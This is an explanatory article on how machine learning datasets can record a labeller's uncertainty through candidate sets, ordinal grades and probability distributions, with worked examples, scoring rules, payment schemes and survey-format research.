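# Candidate sets, probabilities and ordinal grades: how to record a labeller's uncertainty in machine learning data

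## What a single label leaves out

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching answers to examples so that a machine learning model can learn from them. For instance, a person might mark a photograph "wolf" or an online comment "toxic". Developers train a model on thousands or millions of these labelled examples and keep some back to test it. Practitioners call the answers "ground truth", which Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) define as the labels that people assume to be correct when they train and evaluate models. Labellers are often unsure of their answers, but the usual format has no place to record that uncertainty.

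Other formats can record the uncertainty of a labeller (the person who assigns labels). The labeller can tick every answer that might be right, rank the answers, grade their own confidence as low, medium or high, or give each answer a probability. Richer answers generally take longer to give, and people are better at some kinds than others. So anyone who builds a dataset has to decide how much detail to ask for, and in particular whether exact numbers are worth the effort.

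A classification task starts with items, such as photos or sentences, and a fixed list of K classes. The standard answer is a hard label, which assigns one class to each item and does not record any doubt. Software stores it as a list of K numbers, with a one for the chosen class and zeros everywhere else. If the classes are wolf, dog, coyote and fox, in that order, "wolf" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0).

Doubt can be lost at more than one point before the labels become that row of numbers. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and described four stages. A team designs the task, recruits labellers and collects their answers, checks the quality, and then either repairs the data or settles on the final labels. If the design allows exactly one answer (a forced choice), the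 doubt never enters the data. If several people label each item and the team keeps only the most common answer, the doubt is lost at the last stage. Three of the ten interviewees believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous but still had to produce one label for each, because the project's next step required it.

### Where the doubt comes from

A labeller may be unsure how to label a photo of a wolf-like animal for different reasons. The item may be ambiguous, for example because the light is poor and the animal has turned its head away, so nobody could identify it from the picture. The labeller may lack knowledge. A zoologist would recognise the species at a glance in a sharp picture, but this labeller has never learned to tell a coyote from a small wolf. Or people may differ over what the classes mean. Everyone may know that the animal is a cross between a wolf and a dog, but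 the instructions do not say which class a cross belongs to.

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against the ideal of one correct answer per item. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) credits them with identifying three sources of disagreement: ambiguous content, unclear guidelines, and differences in what labellers know or how they understand the task. These closely match the three sources above.

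These sources of uncertainty need different fixes. A better photo helps with poor light, training helps the labeller who does not know coyotes, and only a new line in the instructions helps with the wolf-dog. Harvey and colleagues also distinguish items that contain too little information from instructions that do, and they list carelessness separately. They cite research on managers who treated widespread low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of labellers, which does not fix disagreement caused by a dark photograph. High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct either, since labellers who misread an instruction in the same way will agree on the wrong label.

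Sometimes nobody can know the correct label. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients in hospital after cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them (61.7%), so no one will learn whether those patients would have recovered. The researchers filled in the missing labels by ten defensible methods and trained models on each version. The models did about equally well on patients with known outcomes, but for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%. If the dataset had recorded only one label per patient, its users could not have seen that some labels depended on the choice of method.

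*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much labelling error comes from the items and how much from the people. It splits error into a part that belongs to the item, a part that reflects a person's stable habits, and a part that comes and goes with tiredness or distraction. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and reviewed the answers two months later. When the researchers took the consensus as the truth, items varied most, with a standard deviation in the model of 0.74, compared with 0.30 for labellers and 0.22 for rounds. When they instead counted as errors only the answers that labellers themselves later rejected, the order flipped, with 1.19 for labellers and 0.05 for items. Four people are too few to give a reliable figure for labellers in general, but the reversal shows that the share of doubt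 attributed to the item depends on whose answer counts as correct.

### One belief in five formats

Suppose a labeller looks at the forest photo and believes the animal is a wolf with probability of about 0.55, a dog with 0.35, a coyote with 0.10, and certainly not a fox. The record of this belief will vary greatly with the elicitation, meaning the question and interface through which the labeller answers.

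| Format | What the dataset records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | (1, 0, 0, 0) | All doubt |
| Candidate set | {wolf, dog} or {wolf, dog, coyote} | Which member is likelier |
| Ranking | wolf, dog, coyote, fox | How far apart the classes are |
| Ordinal grade | wolf, medium confidence | The rival classes, and any fixed number |
| Personal distribution | (0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0) | The reason for the doubt, and how firm the numbers are |

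The candidate set has two entries in the table because its contents depend on the labeller's inclusion threshold, which is how likely a class must seem before the labeller ticks it. The coyote is included at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.2. A set of ticks can also mean either that one of the ticked classes is right or that all of them are. Every version of this set rules out the fox, which is the useful information for some purposes.

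A ranking records the order of all four classes but not how probable each one is. The labeller would give the same ranking whether the probabilities were 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which is near certainty, or 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, which is close to a blind guess. The ordinal grade gives some idea of how sure the labeller is, but it doesn't record that the main alternative is a dog, and one person's "medium" may be another's "low".

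The last row is a soft label, which gives every class a probability, summing to one. When a single labeller states it about their own uncertainty, it is a personal distribution. In principle it is the most complete of the five formats, since the other four can be derived from it once thresholds are set. But it assumes that the labeller's beliefs are precise enough to express as exact probabilities. A person who can't say whether 0.55 or 0.60 fits better still has to type one of them, and people using the dataset will treat the second digit as real. A credal set avoids this by holding a whole range of distributions. None of the five formats records *why* the labeller hesitates, and a labeller looking at a badly lit photo can give the same four probabilities as one who doesn't know what coyotes look like.

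Some projects give labellers a cruder way to record uncertainty. Labellers for GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments sorted by emotion, could mark a comment as very unclear instead of choosing emotions. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) counts 3,411 such rows among 211,225, or about 1.6%. A hard label could not have recorded those answers, but "very unclear" doesn't show which emotions the labeller was considering.

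### A doubtful person and a divided crowd

Collecting hard labels from many people gives probabilities without asking anyone for a number. If M labellers each choose one class, the probability of a class is the share of labellers who chose it. This crowd distribution is also a soft label, though it may not match what any one labeller believes.

The best-known example is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). It is built on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photos, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cat, deer, ship and truck. The team recruited 2,571 people online, and each chose one of the ten labels for each of 200 images. The dataset contains 511,400 judgements, an average of 51 per image and never fewer than 47. The low resolution suited the study because people disagree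 too little about sharp photos of distinct objects for the disagreement to be measured. The team argued that training on the most popular label alone is ideal only if every other class has a probability of zero, which is plainly false for a blurred animal.

Much later work on soft labels starts from this dataset, and some goes further than Peterson and colleagues did. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, maintain that for ambiguous items the crowd distribution *is* the ground truth. If three people label a picture cat and two label it dog, the right answer on this view is 3 to 2, which a majority vote discards. The argument has some merit, and *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) makes the related point that "variation" is a better word than "disagreement", because two different answers may both be acceptable. But five votes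 are a small sample. If 60% of all possible labellers would say cat, only about a third of five-person groups would split 3 to 2 for cat. The typical error in the cat share is about 22 percentage points with five labellers and 7 with 51.

More votes solve that problem, but not the one that *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) raised. If every labeller is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another, and must choose one, they all choose the first. The crowd distribution is then (1, 0), the same as if they had all been certain. Averaging the labellers' personal distributions instead gives (0.51, 0.49). Adding a thousand labellers with the same beliefs would not change the crowd distribution, because each labeller's doubt is lost when they choose a single label.

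If fifty labellers of the forest photo all hold the belief (0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0) and each gives the most probable class as a hard label, all fifty choose "wolf" and the crowd distribution is (1, 0, 0, 0). If instead a hundred labellers see the photo, and 55 are certain it shows a wolf, 35 a dog and 10 a coyote, the crowd distribution is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0), even though none of them has any doubt. The same four numbers can therefore describe one uncertain person or a hundred confident people who disagree.

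Real crowds are less uniform than the 51% case. People's beliefs vary, so some of those near the middle vote the other way, and part of the private doubt shows up in the vote. Collins and colleagues checked how much by collecting probabilities from 248 people for 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 images, about six people per image, and comparing the result with CIFAR-10H. They compared entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Across images, the entropy of the two kinds of label had a correlation of 0.596, which is clear but far from perfect. Two features of the study make this figure harder to interpret. Most of the images were ones on which the CIFAR-10H crowd had already split, and the researchers asked participants to consider how 100 other workers might respond, so their probabilities may be partly a forecast of the crowd's answers as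 well as a record of their own doubt.

Even simple material produces both kinds of uncertainty. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed people images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, and asked them to answer yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits. With about six labellers per image, about 40% of the images did not get a unanimous response. On an average image, 14% of the labellers used "unsure" at least once. The "unsure" option records hesitation that a count of forced choices would miss.

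Individual doubt and disagreement between people may also need different remedies. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, using an interface that measured doubt and disagreement separately. Among the tenth of items with the most individual doubt, extra context reduced that doubt by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines written after group discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. But giving context for every item raised disagreement by 2.06% and 3.54%, perhaps because people who saw more became surer of different answers.

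The same person may also label an item differently when asked twice. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that labellers gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of those reversals must come from near-ties in the labeller's mind and some from inattention, and a hard label collected once reveals neither. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that reported testing whether labellers repeat their answers, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

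### Scoring a prediction against an uncertain label

A model usually outputs probabilities too, so training and testing need a way to compare its distribution with the label. Let p be the label and q the model's prediction, and suppose q for the forest photo is 0.90 wolf, 0.06 dog, 0.03 coyote and 0.01 fox.

**Cross-entropy** is the usual training penalty, and lower is better. It multiplies the negative logarithm of the model's probability for each class, qₖ, by the label's probability, pₖ, and sums the results: H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ. With natural logarithms and the labeller's personal distribution as the label, the prediction above scores 1.39.

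**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence**, defined as KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), is the part of that penalty that a better prediction could remove. Pavlovic and colleagues describe it as the expected excess surprisal from using the model's distribution in place of the human one. A prediction that matched the labeller's belief exactly would still have a cross-entropy of 0.93, the entropy of that belief. The divergence here is therefore 1.39 − 0.93, or about 0.47 when calculated from the unrounded values.

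Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that the two measures differ only by a constant when the label is fixed, so a model that minimises one minimises the other. But the ranking of the two predictions reverses when the hard label (1, 0, 0, 0) replaces the personal distribution. The confident prediction then scores 0.11, while a faithful copy of the labeller's belief scores 0.60. Training on the hard label therefore pushes the model to be more certain than the labeller was.

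**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing is true. If the labeller is calibrated and gives "wolf" a probability of 0.55 on each of 100 photos, about 55 of them should show wolves. Checking this takes many photos and an accepted answer for each. The result can depend on how that answer is chosen. Tao and colleagues show that a model calibrated against majority labels can still be badly overconfident about what a randomly chosen labeller would say.

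## Candidate sets: what it means to tick several labels

If Y is the set of K classes, a candidate set C is any non-empty subset of Y. Four classes allow 15 such sets, from single classes such as {wolf} to the set of all four. The set {wolf, dog} becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) when stored in the same way as a hard label. Cross-entropy and calibration both need probabilities, which a candidate set does not contain.

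The set has to be non-empty only if the correct class is sure to be on the list, an assumption that *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes as a "closed world". In an open world, an empty set can mean that the correct class is not on the list. If the photo shows a jackal and the list has no jackal label, a labeller who recognises the animal will want to tick nothing. A project likely to include such items needs a "none of these" box, because otherwise an empty answer looks the same as a skipped question.

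### What the ticks mean

The row (1, 1, 0, 0) can record quite different judgements. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, distinguish two kinds of set. In an **epistemic** set, exactly one member is true, but the person doesn't know which. For example, someone who roughly knows when a president was born can give a range of years, which describes that person's knowledge. In an **ontic** set, all the members are true together, like the languages a person speaks. Better information could narrow the range of years, but it would not remove a language that the person speaks.

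The ontic reading is the normal one in multi-label data, where an item can have several correct labels. A photo of a wolf and a dog standing side by side should have both labels.

Labelling also produces sets that fit neither description. If the instructions don't cover wolf-dog crosses, a labeller may know exactly what the animal is and still tick both "wolf" and "dog", meaning that each is a reasonable answer. A sharper picture would not remove either tick, and there is only one animal. People who judge AI outputs face the same situation when a guideline could justify either of two verdicts.

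Suppose a labeller ticks wolf and dog for the badly lit forest photo, meaning "one of these", and the project stores the row in a multi-label dataset. The row now means that the photo contains both a wolf and a dog. A model trained on many such rows will learn to report two animals whenever one grey animal stands in poor light. Test scores also depend on how the ticks are read. If the model answers "dog", it is half right under the ontic reading, because it missed the wolf, and fully right if the ticks mean that both labels are reasonable. Under the reading the labeller intended, nobody can tell from the ticks whether the answer is right.

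The error also affects simple counts. In a set of 100 photos with one animal in each, labellers might tick {wolf} for 40, {wolf, dog} for 30 and {dog} for 30. Couso and Dubois's rule for epistemic sets gives a range for the number of wolves. The lower limit, 40, counts the sets that contain only wolf, and the upper limit, 70, counts every set that includes wolf. An analyst who takes the sets as ontic will instead report exactly 70 wolves and 60 dogs, a total of 130 animals when there are only 100.

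The wording of the question can prevent this. "Which of these could the animal be?" asks for an epistemic set, "Which animals are in the picture?" for an ontic one, and "Which labels would you accept?" for the reasonable answers. Dataset publishers should include the question, because the ones and zeros look the same whichever one was asked.

### Why a set is not an even split

Most training software expects probabilities, so people tend to turn {wolf, dog} into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Couso and Dubois trace this habit to Laplace, who held that equally possible options should count as equally probable.

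Suppose two labellers both tick wolf and dog, but one considers them equally likely while the other gives wolf 90% and dog 10%. Converting the ticks to an even split matches the first labeller's belief exactly but misrepresents the second's. Over 100 similar photos, the second labeller expects about 90 wolves, while the converted labels imply 50. The KL divergence from that labeller's belief to the even split is 0.37. As with forced choice, recruiting more people who share the second labeller's belief does not correct the error.

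The even split also depends on how a project divides its classes. Suppose a labeller ticks wolf, coyote and dog. Equal shares give each a third, so the chance of a wild animal is two thirds. If the project had offered only "wild" and "domestic", the same labeller would have ticked both, and the chance of a wild animal would have been one half, even though the photo and the labeller's belief were the same. Couso and Dubois make the general objection that a uniform distribution can stop being uniform when someone relabels or regroups the values.

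*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* represents a set by a function that assigns 1 to any group of classes that overlaps the set and 0 to any other group. If C is {wolf, dog}, then "wolf", "dog" and "wolf or dog" all score 1, because the function takes the larger of the two individual scores, whereas probabilities would be added. A score of 1 means only "not ruled out". On this reading, the ticks exclude coyote and fox but leave open every division of probability between wolf and dog, including 50/50 and 90/10.

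### How likely a label must be to get a tick

Even the claim that the unticked classes are impossible is often too strong. A class that the labeller considers possible still gets no tick if it falls below their inclusion threshold. The belief about the forest photo (wolf 0.55, dog 0.35, coyote 0.10, fox 0) can produce four different answers:

| Inclusion threshold | Candidate set | Chance that it contains the right class |
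|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | {wolf, dog, coyote} | 100% |
| 0.2 | {wolf, dog} | 90% |
| 0.4 | {wolf} | 55% |
| 0.6 | empty | 0% |

The last column gives the labeller's own estimate of the chance that the set contains the correct label. If the labeller is calibrated, this is also the expected coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label over many such photos. The last row shows that a high threshold can leave nothing to tick even when the labeller has a clear favourite, which is a reason to tell labellers to tick at least one box.

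Two people with identical beliefs can therefore hand in different sets, and the dataset will show a disagreement that does not exist. The size of a set is also hard to interpret. *On the Study of Crowdsourced Labeled Data and Annotators* (Beñaran-Muñoz, 2018) proposes giving small sets more weight when combining answers, assuming that confident labellers tick fewer boxes and tend to know more. That may work on average, but a cautious zoologist who ticks every label she considers more than 5% likely would count for less than a hasty beginner who ticks only the likeliest one.

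Beñaran-Muñoz also points out that the standard machine learning problem of learning from candidate labels assumes that every set contains the true label, but real labellers may leave it out. The table shows that this can happen even when their beliefs contain no mistake.

### Being right and being informative

A labeller who ticks all four boxes is always right but gives the project no information. Ticking one box gives a lot of information but is more likely to be wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied this trade-off with estimates of quantities. In three studies, people ranked estimates by preference, and their rankings fitted a model in which people add up credit for accuracy and informativeness. Yaniv and Foster suggested that categorisation and diagnosis involve the same trade-off.

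In one of their questions, participants knew that the United Nations had 159 countries in 1987 and had to say which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Only the wide range contains the answer, yet 90% preferred the narrow one. The narrow range missed by nine countries, but it would have been far more useful to someone who didn't know the answer.

People who give estimates seem to have the same preference as people who receive them. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked three groups 42 general-knowledge questions. One group had to give ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. The median participant would have had to make the ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. Another group chose from ready-made scales, such as decades or centuries, using whatever level of detail felt comfortable, as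 if answering a friend. Their ranges contained the answer 55% of the time. Asking for 95% certainty did not make the ranges significantly wider.

These results are for ranges of numbers, and a list of four animals is easier to think about, but they are a reason to doubt that an instruction such as "tick everything with at least a 5% chance" will produce sets that rarely omit the right answer. However, participants who had to be 95% sure made larger errors where they gave wider ranges, with a correlation of 0.76, although some of that may come from questions that used very different scales. If the same holds for ticks, the number of boxes ticked could help to identify doubtful items even when the sets omit the right answer too often.

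A narrow answer is not necessarily a sign of overconfidence. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern argues this using the example of predicting who will win a party's nomination. Naming one candidate is more informative than naming two, and a sensible person may accept the extra risk of being wrong. For a dataset, the labeller's motive matters less than the result, because the answer is missing a real possibility even if the labeller left it out to be helpful.

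Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer, and found that they often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, particularly when they knew little. An answer vague enough to be safe would have seemed too vague to be worth giving. People could avoid this conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available. A labeller who would have to tick nearly every class faces a similar conflict, so a "don't know" button may keep some labellers from ticking too few classes.

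### What overlapping sets reveal

Combining several people's candidate sets can identify an answer that none of them could identify alone. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, describe two workers labelling a picture of a big cat. One is sure that it is a cheetah or a leopard, and the other that it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each has to pick one label, the first may say leopard and the second jaguar, and both are wrong. If they can tick every label they consider possible, cheetah gets two ticks, and leopard and jaguar get one each.

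This works because the two workers are unsure about different things. If both hesitated between cheetah and leopard, their sets would be identical, and adding more workers with the same doubt would not settle the answer. The argument also requires the epistemic reading, because it assumes that one label is correct and that every worker's set contains it.

Taking only the classes that appear in every set would be risky, since one careless labeller could eliminate the right answer. Counting the ticks for each class makes a single mistake less damaging. Election theorists call this kind of ballot approval voting, and the winner is usually the option with the most approvals. Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, found that when each voter approves a fixed number of options, this winner is generally also the option most likely to be the best, but they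 identified situations in which another way of combining the votes does better.

### Paying for honest ticks

Labellers who earn the same amount for any answer can tick every box and move on. Shah and colleagues therefore designed a payment rule under which labellers earn the most by ticking honestly. The project mixes in items with known answers, without telling the labeller which ones they are. Pay depends on how many boxes the labeller ticked for those items and whether the right answer was among them.

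They first showed that no payment rule can get every labeller to tick exactly the classes they think possible. Suppose there are two classes, wolf and dog. A labeller who is certain of wolf must earn more by ticking wolf alone than by ticking both, or they have no reason to leave out dog. Say that a correct single tick earns 100 cents, a wrong one earns nothing, and ticking both earns 99. A labeller who gives dog a 0.5% chance expects 99.5 cents from ticking wolf alone, so they leave out a class they think possible. If the gap between the two payments were smaller, labellers would still leave out a class when they gave it a small enough chance.

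The researchers avoided this problem by assuming that beliefs are coarse, meaning that a labeller gives each class either no chance or a chance greater than some fixed number ρ, so tiny doubts like 0.5% do not occur. They supported this assumption with psychological research, including George Miller's estimate that people can distinguish only about seven levels. ρ must be less than 1/K, because a labeller with no idea gives every class a chance of 1/K and should tick them all.

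Let *a* be the guaranteed pay, *b* the largest possible bonus, and xᵢ the number of boxes ticked on the i-th item with a known answer. If every one of those sets contains the right answer, the rule is:

payment = a + b(1 − ρ)^Σ(xᵢ − 1)

If even one set leaves out the right answer, the labeller loses the whole bonus and receives only *a*. Each wrong tick cuts the remaining bonus by a fraction ρ.

Suppose the guaranteed pay is 10 cents, the largest bonus is 100 cents and ρ is 0.2. With one known item and four classes, a labeller whose set contains the right answer earns 110 cents for one tick, 90 for two and 61.2 for four. A labeller whose set leaves out the right answer earns 10. With three known items, a labeller who ticks one, two and four boxes, and includes the right answer each time, makes four wrong ticks and gets a bonus of 100 × 0.8⁴, or about 41 cents.

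The best choice for the labeller depends on ρ. For the forest photo, the labeller's average bonus from each set would be as follows.

| Boxes ticked | Average bonus if ρ = 0.05 | Average bonus if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| wolf | 55.0 cents | 55.0 cents |
| wolf, dog | 85.5 cents | **72.0 cents** |
| wolf, dog, coyote | **90.3 cents** | 64.0 cents |
| all four | 85.7 cents | 51.2 cents |

With ρ at 0.05, the labeller does best by ticking all three animals they consider possible, as intended. With ρ at 0.2, the coyote's 10% chance breaks the assumption about coarse beliefs, and the labeller does better to leave it out. Shah and colleagues proved that in such cases the labeller should add classes from the most to the least likely, as long as each new class contributes more than a fraction ρ of the total probability of the ticked set. A project can therefore use the payment rule to set the threshold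 for including a class, instead of leaving it to each labeller's temperament.

This threshold is relative. If the labeller's beliefs were wolf 0.71, dog 0.19 and coyote 0.10, they would tick dog at ρ = 0.2, because 0.19 is 21% of the combined 0.90 for wolf and dog. Shah and colleagues also give a rule for a fixed threshold σ below one half. Apart from a constant, it awards one point if the set contains the right answer and deducts σ for each tick. Ticking a class with probability p changes the expected score by p − σ, so it raises the score only when p is greater than σ. At σ = 0.2, the labeller in this example would not tick dog. This rule is easier to explain to labellers, and they don't lose the whole bonus after one miss.

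The main rule can be harsh, because a labeller whose sets contain the right answer 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting through ten known items without a miss. The rule also assumes that labellers try to maximise their average pay. A labeller who dislikes risk would tick extra boxes for safety, and the researchers' correction for this requires knowing how they value money.

Choosing ρ also involves a compromise, because a low value picks up smaller doubts but pays more to people who tick everything. With three known items and four classes, someone who ticks everything would get a bonus of 63 cents at ρ = 0.05 and 13 cents at ρ = 0.2. If labellers' beliefs are coarse, no other rule that rewards honest ticking and has the same top payment can pay these people less. A project can't simply ask its labellers for ρ either, because, as the researchers note, the numbers people state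 are noisy and don't always match their beliefs.

Shah and colleagues tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran three experiments, each with more than 200 workers, on recognising languages from text, animals from photos, and textures from photos. They randomly assigned each worker to one of four schemes. Two schemes allowed only one label per question, and one of these also let workers skip questions. The other two let workers tick several labels, one with a fixed bonus and the other with the new rule.

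Workers ticked two or three labels in more than 40% of the responses. Compared with the fixed bonus, the new payment rule significantly changed the number of ticks and the correctness of the answer, taken together, in all three experiments (the largest p-value was 0.0062). No worker complained about the interface or the payment. But the researchers called the experiments preliminary, and they did not test whether combining the sets gave better final labels.

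The rule also needs items with one known answer, which suits epistemic sets. But a project can't use it to check whether a labeller has found all the reasonable answers to an ambiguous item unless somebody has first decided what those answers are.

### Tick boxes or a question for each class

Labellers can also give incomplete sets because they stop reading. Survey researchers have studied this for years by comparing a "select all that apply" list with a separate yes/no question for every option. They call the yes/no version "forced-choice", although it allows any number of yeses, unlike a forced choice of one label.

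Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, made 16 comparisons between check-all lists and yes/no questions in student surveys at Washington State University. Students marked an average of 4.1 options on the lists and 5.0 with yes/no questions. The yes/no questions took about two and a half times as long on average. Clicking "no" accounts for some of the extra time, but the researchers concluded that students also thought harder about each option.

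They attribute this to what psychologists call satisficing, where people reading a list tend to pick the first options they can justify and then move on. The response times support this explanation. Students who spent longer than average on the lists marked 5.6 options, compared with 3.7 for the rest. The researchers also showed ten of the questions with the options in reverse order. Among the faster students, options in the top three places got significantly more ticks than those in the bottom three on eight of these questions, compared with only one among the slower students.

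A labeller who satisfices may see "wolf" at the top of the list, tick it and go to the next photo. The dataset will record {wolf}, as it would if the labeller had considered "dog" and rejected it. According to Smyth and colleagues, a blank box can mean that the option does not apply, that the person is undecided, or that the person overlooked it. If the form asks for a yes or no on each class, a "no" at least shows that the labeller answered the question. Shuffling the classes would stop one class from always benefiting from the top position, but labellers could still stop before the end of the list.

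Some people tend to agree with whatever they are asked, so more ticks are not necessarily more accurate. Smyth and colleagues tested for this by adding a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of their yes/no questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new option should have reduced the number of yeses, but it did not.

In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) asked 4,581 American adults about unpleasant events, such as losing a job or being overcharged by a mechanic. They assumed that people are more likely to hide such events than to invent them. All twelve events were reported more often in the yes/no format than in the tick-all-that-apply format, by an average of 8 percentage points. For overcharging, the figures were 52% with yes/no questions and 36% with tick-all. Lau and Kennedy concluded that the yes/no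 answers were more accurate, and their organisation, the Pew Research Center, now uses that format whenever it can. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on their assumption because they did not check the answers against records.

The order of the events from most to least common hardly changed between the formats. Tick boxes may therefore be good enough for a project that only needs to find out which classes labellers confuse most often. Lau and Kennedy found mixed evidence on the effect of position in the list. In a separate survey about personality traits, the first trait on the tick list had a 14.4-point advantage over the last, but there was no such advantage with yes/no questions. For the unpleasant events, the top position had about the same advantage in both formats.

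The size of the gap varies widely between studies. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* describes a study with an average difference of 24 points across 16 choices, and suggests that the gap may be this large because the study mixed online and face-to-face interviews or asked the yes/no questions one by one instead of in a grid. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports a difference of only 0.05 points in one of its own surveys, and argues that researchers who study how people use products should not abandon tick lists yet.

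Most of these surveys asked people about their own lives and opinions, where several answers can be true at once. An extra yes always makes an epistemic set less informative, so it is useful only if it also makes the set more likely to contain the right class. A project can test this by having labellers use both formats on items with known answers, and checking whether the extra yeses raise coverage by more than the same number of random ticks would. The wording also matters, because a doubtful labeller may say no to "Is this a wolf?" but yes to "Could this be a wolf?", which asks about possibility.

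Because of the survey findings, Pavlovic and colleagues asked labellers to answer yes, no or unsure for each digit in their study of handwritten numerals. Ten questions per image are manageable, but a thousand would not be, so a project with that many classes would first have to cut the list to a few plausible candidates and might remove the right one.

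## Why exact probabilities are hard for labellers to give

A personal distribution has a number for every class. The simplest way to collect these numbers is to have the labeller type a percentage in a box beside each class. The labeller can instead set a slider between 0 and 100 for each class, or spread 100 tokens over the classes, so that 55 tokens on "wolf" mean 55%.

The tokens always add up to 100, but typed percentages and separate sliders may not. Probabilities must be **coherent**, meaning they obey the rules of probability. None can be negative. If exactly one class is right, the probabilities of all the classes must add up to one, or 100%, and the probability of "wolf or dog" must equal the probability of "wolf" plus the probability of "dog".

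Suppose a labeller types 60 for wolf, 50 for dog, 20 for coyote and 10 for fox, a total of 140. The traditional objection to such numbers treats them as prices. Someone who gives wolf a 60% chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the animal is a wolf. This labeller would pay $1.40 for four such tickets, one for each animal, and get back one dollar whichever of the four it is.

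Software can divide every number by 1.4, which gives (0.43, 0.36, 0.14, 0.07), but this assumes that the labeller overstated every class in the same proportion. If the labeller typed 50 for dog but meant 10, the intended answer was (0.60, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10). Tokens prevent this problem, but they can't make the answers accurate. A labeller in a hurry may put nearly all the tokens on one or two labels, and a labeller who puts all 100 on "wolf" for every photo gives coherent answers that are often wrong.

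The argument against asking labellers for exact probabilities is that people often have no exact probability in mind, the numbers they report are distorted, and averaging over labellers does not remove the distortion, so a coarser format loses little. The evidence for these four claims is uneven, and the last depends heavily on who the labellers are.

### Whether there is a number to report

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* proposes that people have no fixed probability to report, so they work one out each time they are asked. In this theory, they call a few possible cases to mind and combine them with a starting assumption that all the options are equally likely. Suppose a labeller looks at the forest photo and imagines five similar animals, four of them wolves. If the starting assumption counts as one extra case for each of the two options, "wolf" and "not wolf", the estimate is (4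 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 0.71. If only three of the five imagined animals are wolves the next time, the same labeller's estimate is 0.57.

But a probability can be useful even if the person never had an exact number in mind. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts of political events. About 74% of these were multiples of five percentage points, so the forecasters clearly weren't reporting exact beliefs. Rounding the forecasts to a few broad grades still made them less accurate. The first premise is therefore plausible, but it only shows that the last digit means little, not that 0.7 and 0.9 mean the same thing.

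### Overconfidence and feedback

The best-known distortion is overconfidence. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a question and then give the probability that their choice is right. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the research up to 1980 in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that weather forecasters, who usually had several years of practice, were quite well calibrated. Most other people were overconfident, especially on hard questions. Yaniv and Foster's participants were also overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow.

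Unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, labellers rarely learn whether they were right. *A subjectivist view of calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems about when a coherent person should expect to be calibrated, and the answer depends heavily on feedback. Suppose the instructions don't say whether a wolf-dog cross counts as a wolf, and a labeller gives "wolf" 50% on each of 100 photos of crosses. When the project settles the rule, either all 100 are wolves or none are, so the labeller's probabilities are badly calibrated over the whole set, even though each one was sensible. If the project had announced the rule after the first photo, the labeller could have corrected the other 99.

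Training helps some people give better-calibrated probabilities. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), three training sessions produced the same pattern of learning as a longer course. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. A project could look for such people with a short test, but the test would have to use the kind of item the project labels, since skill at one task may not transfer.

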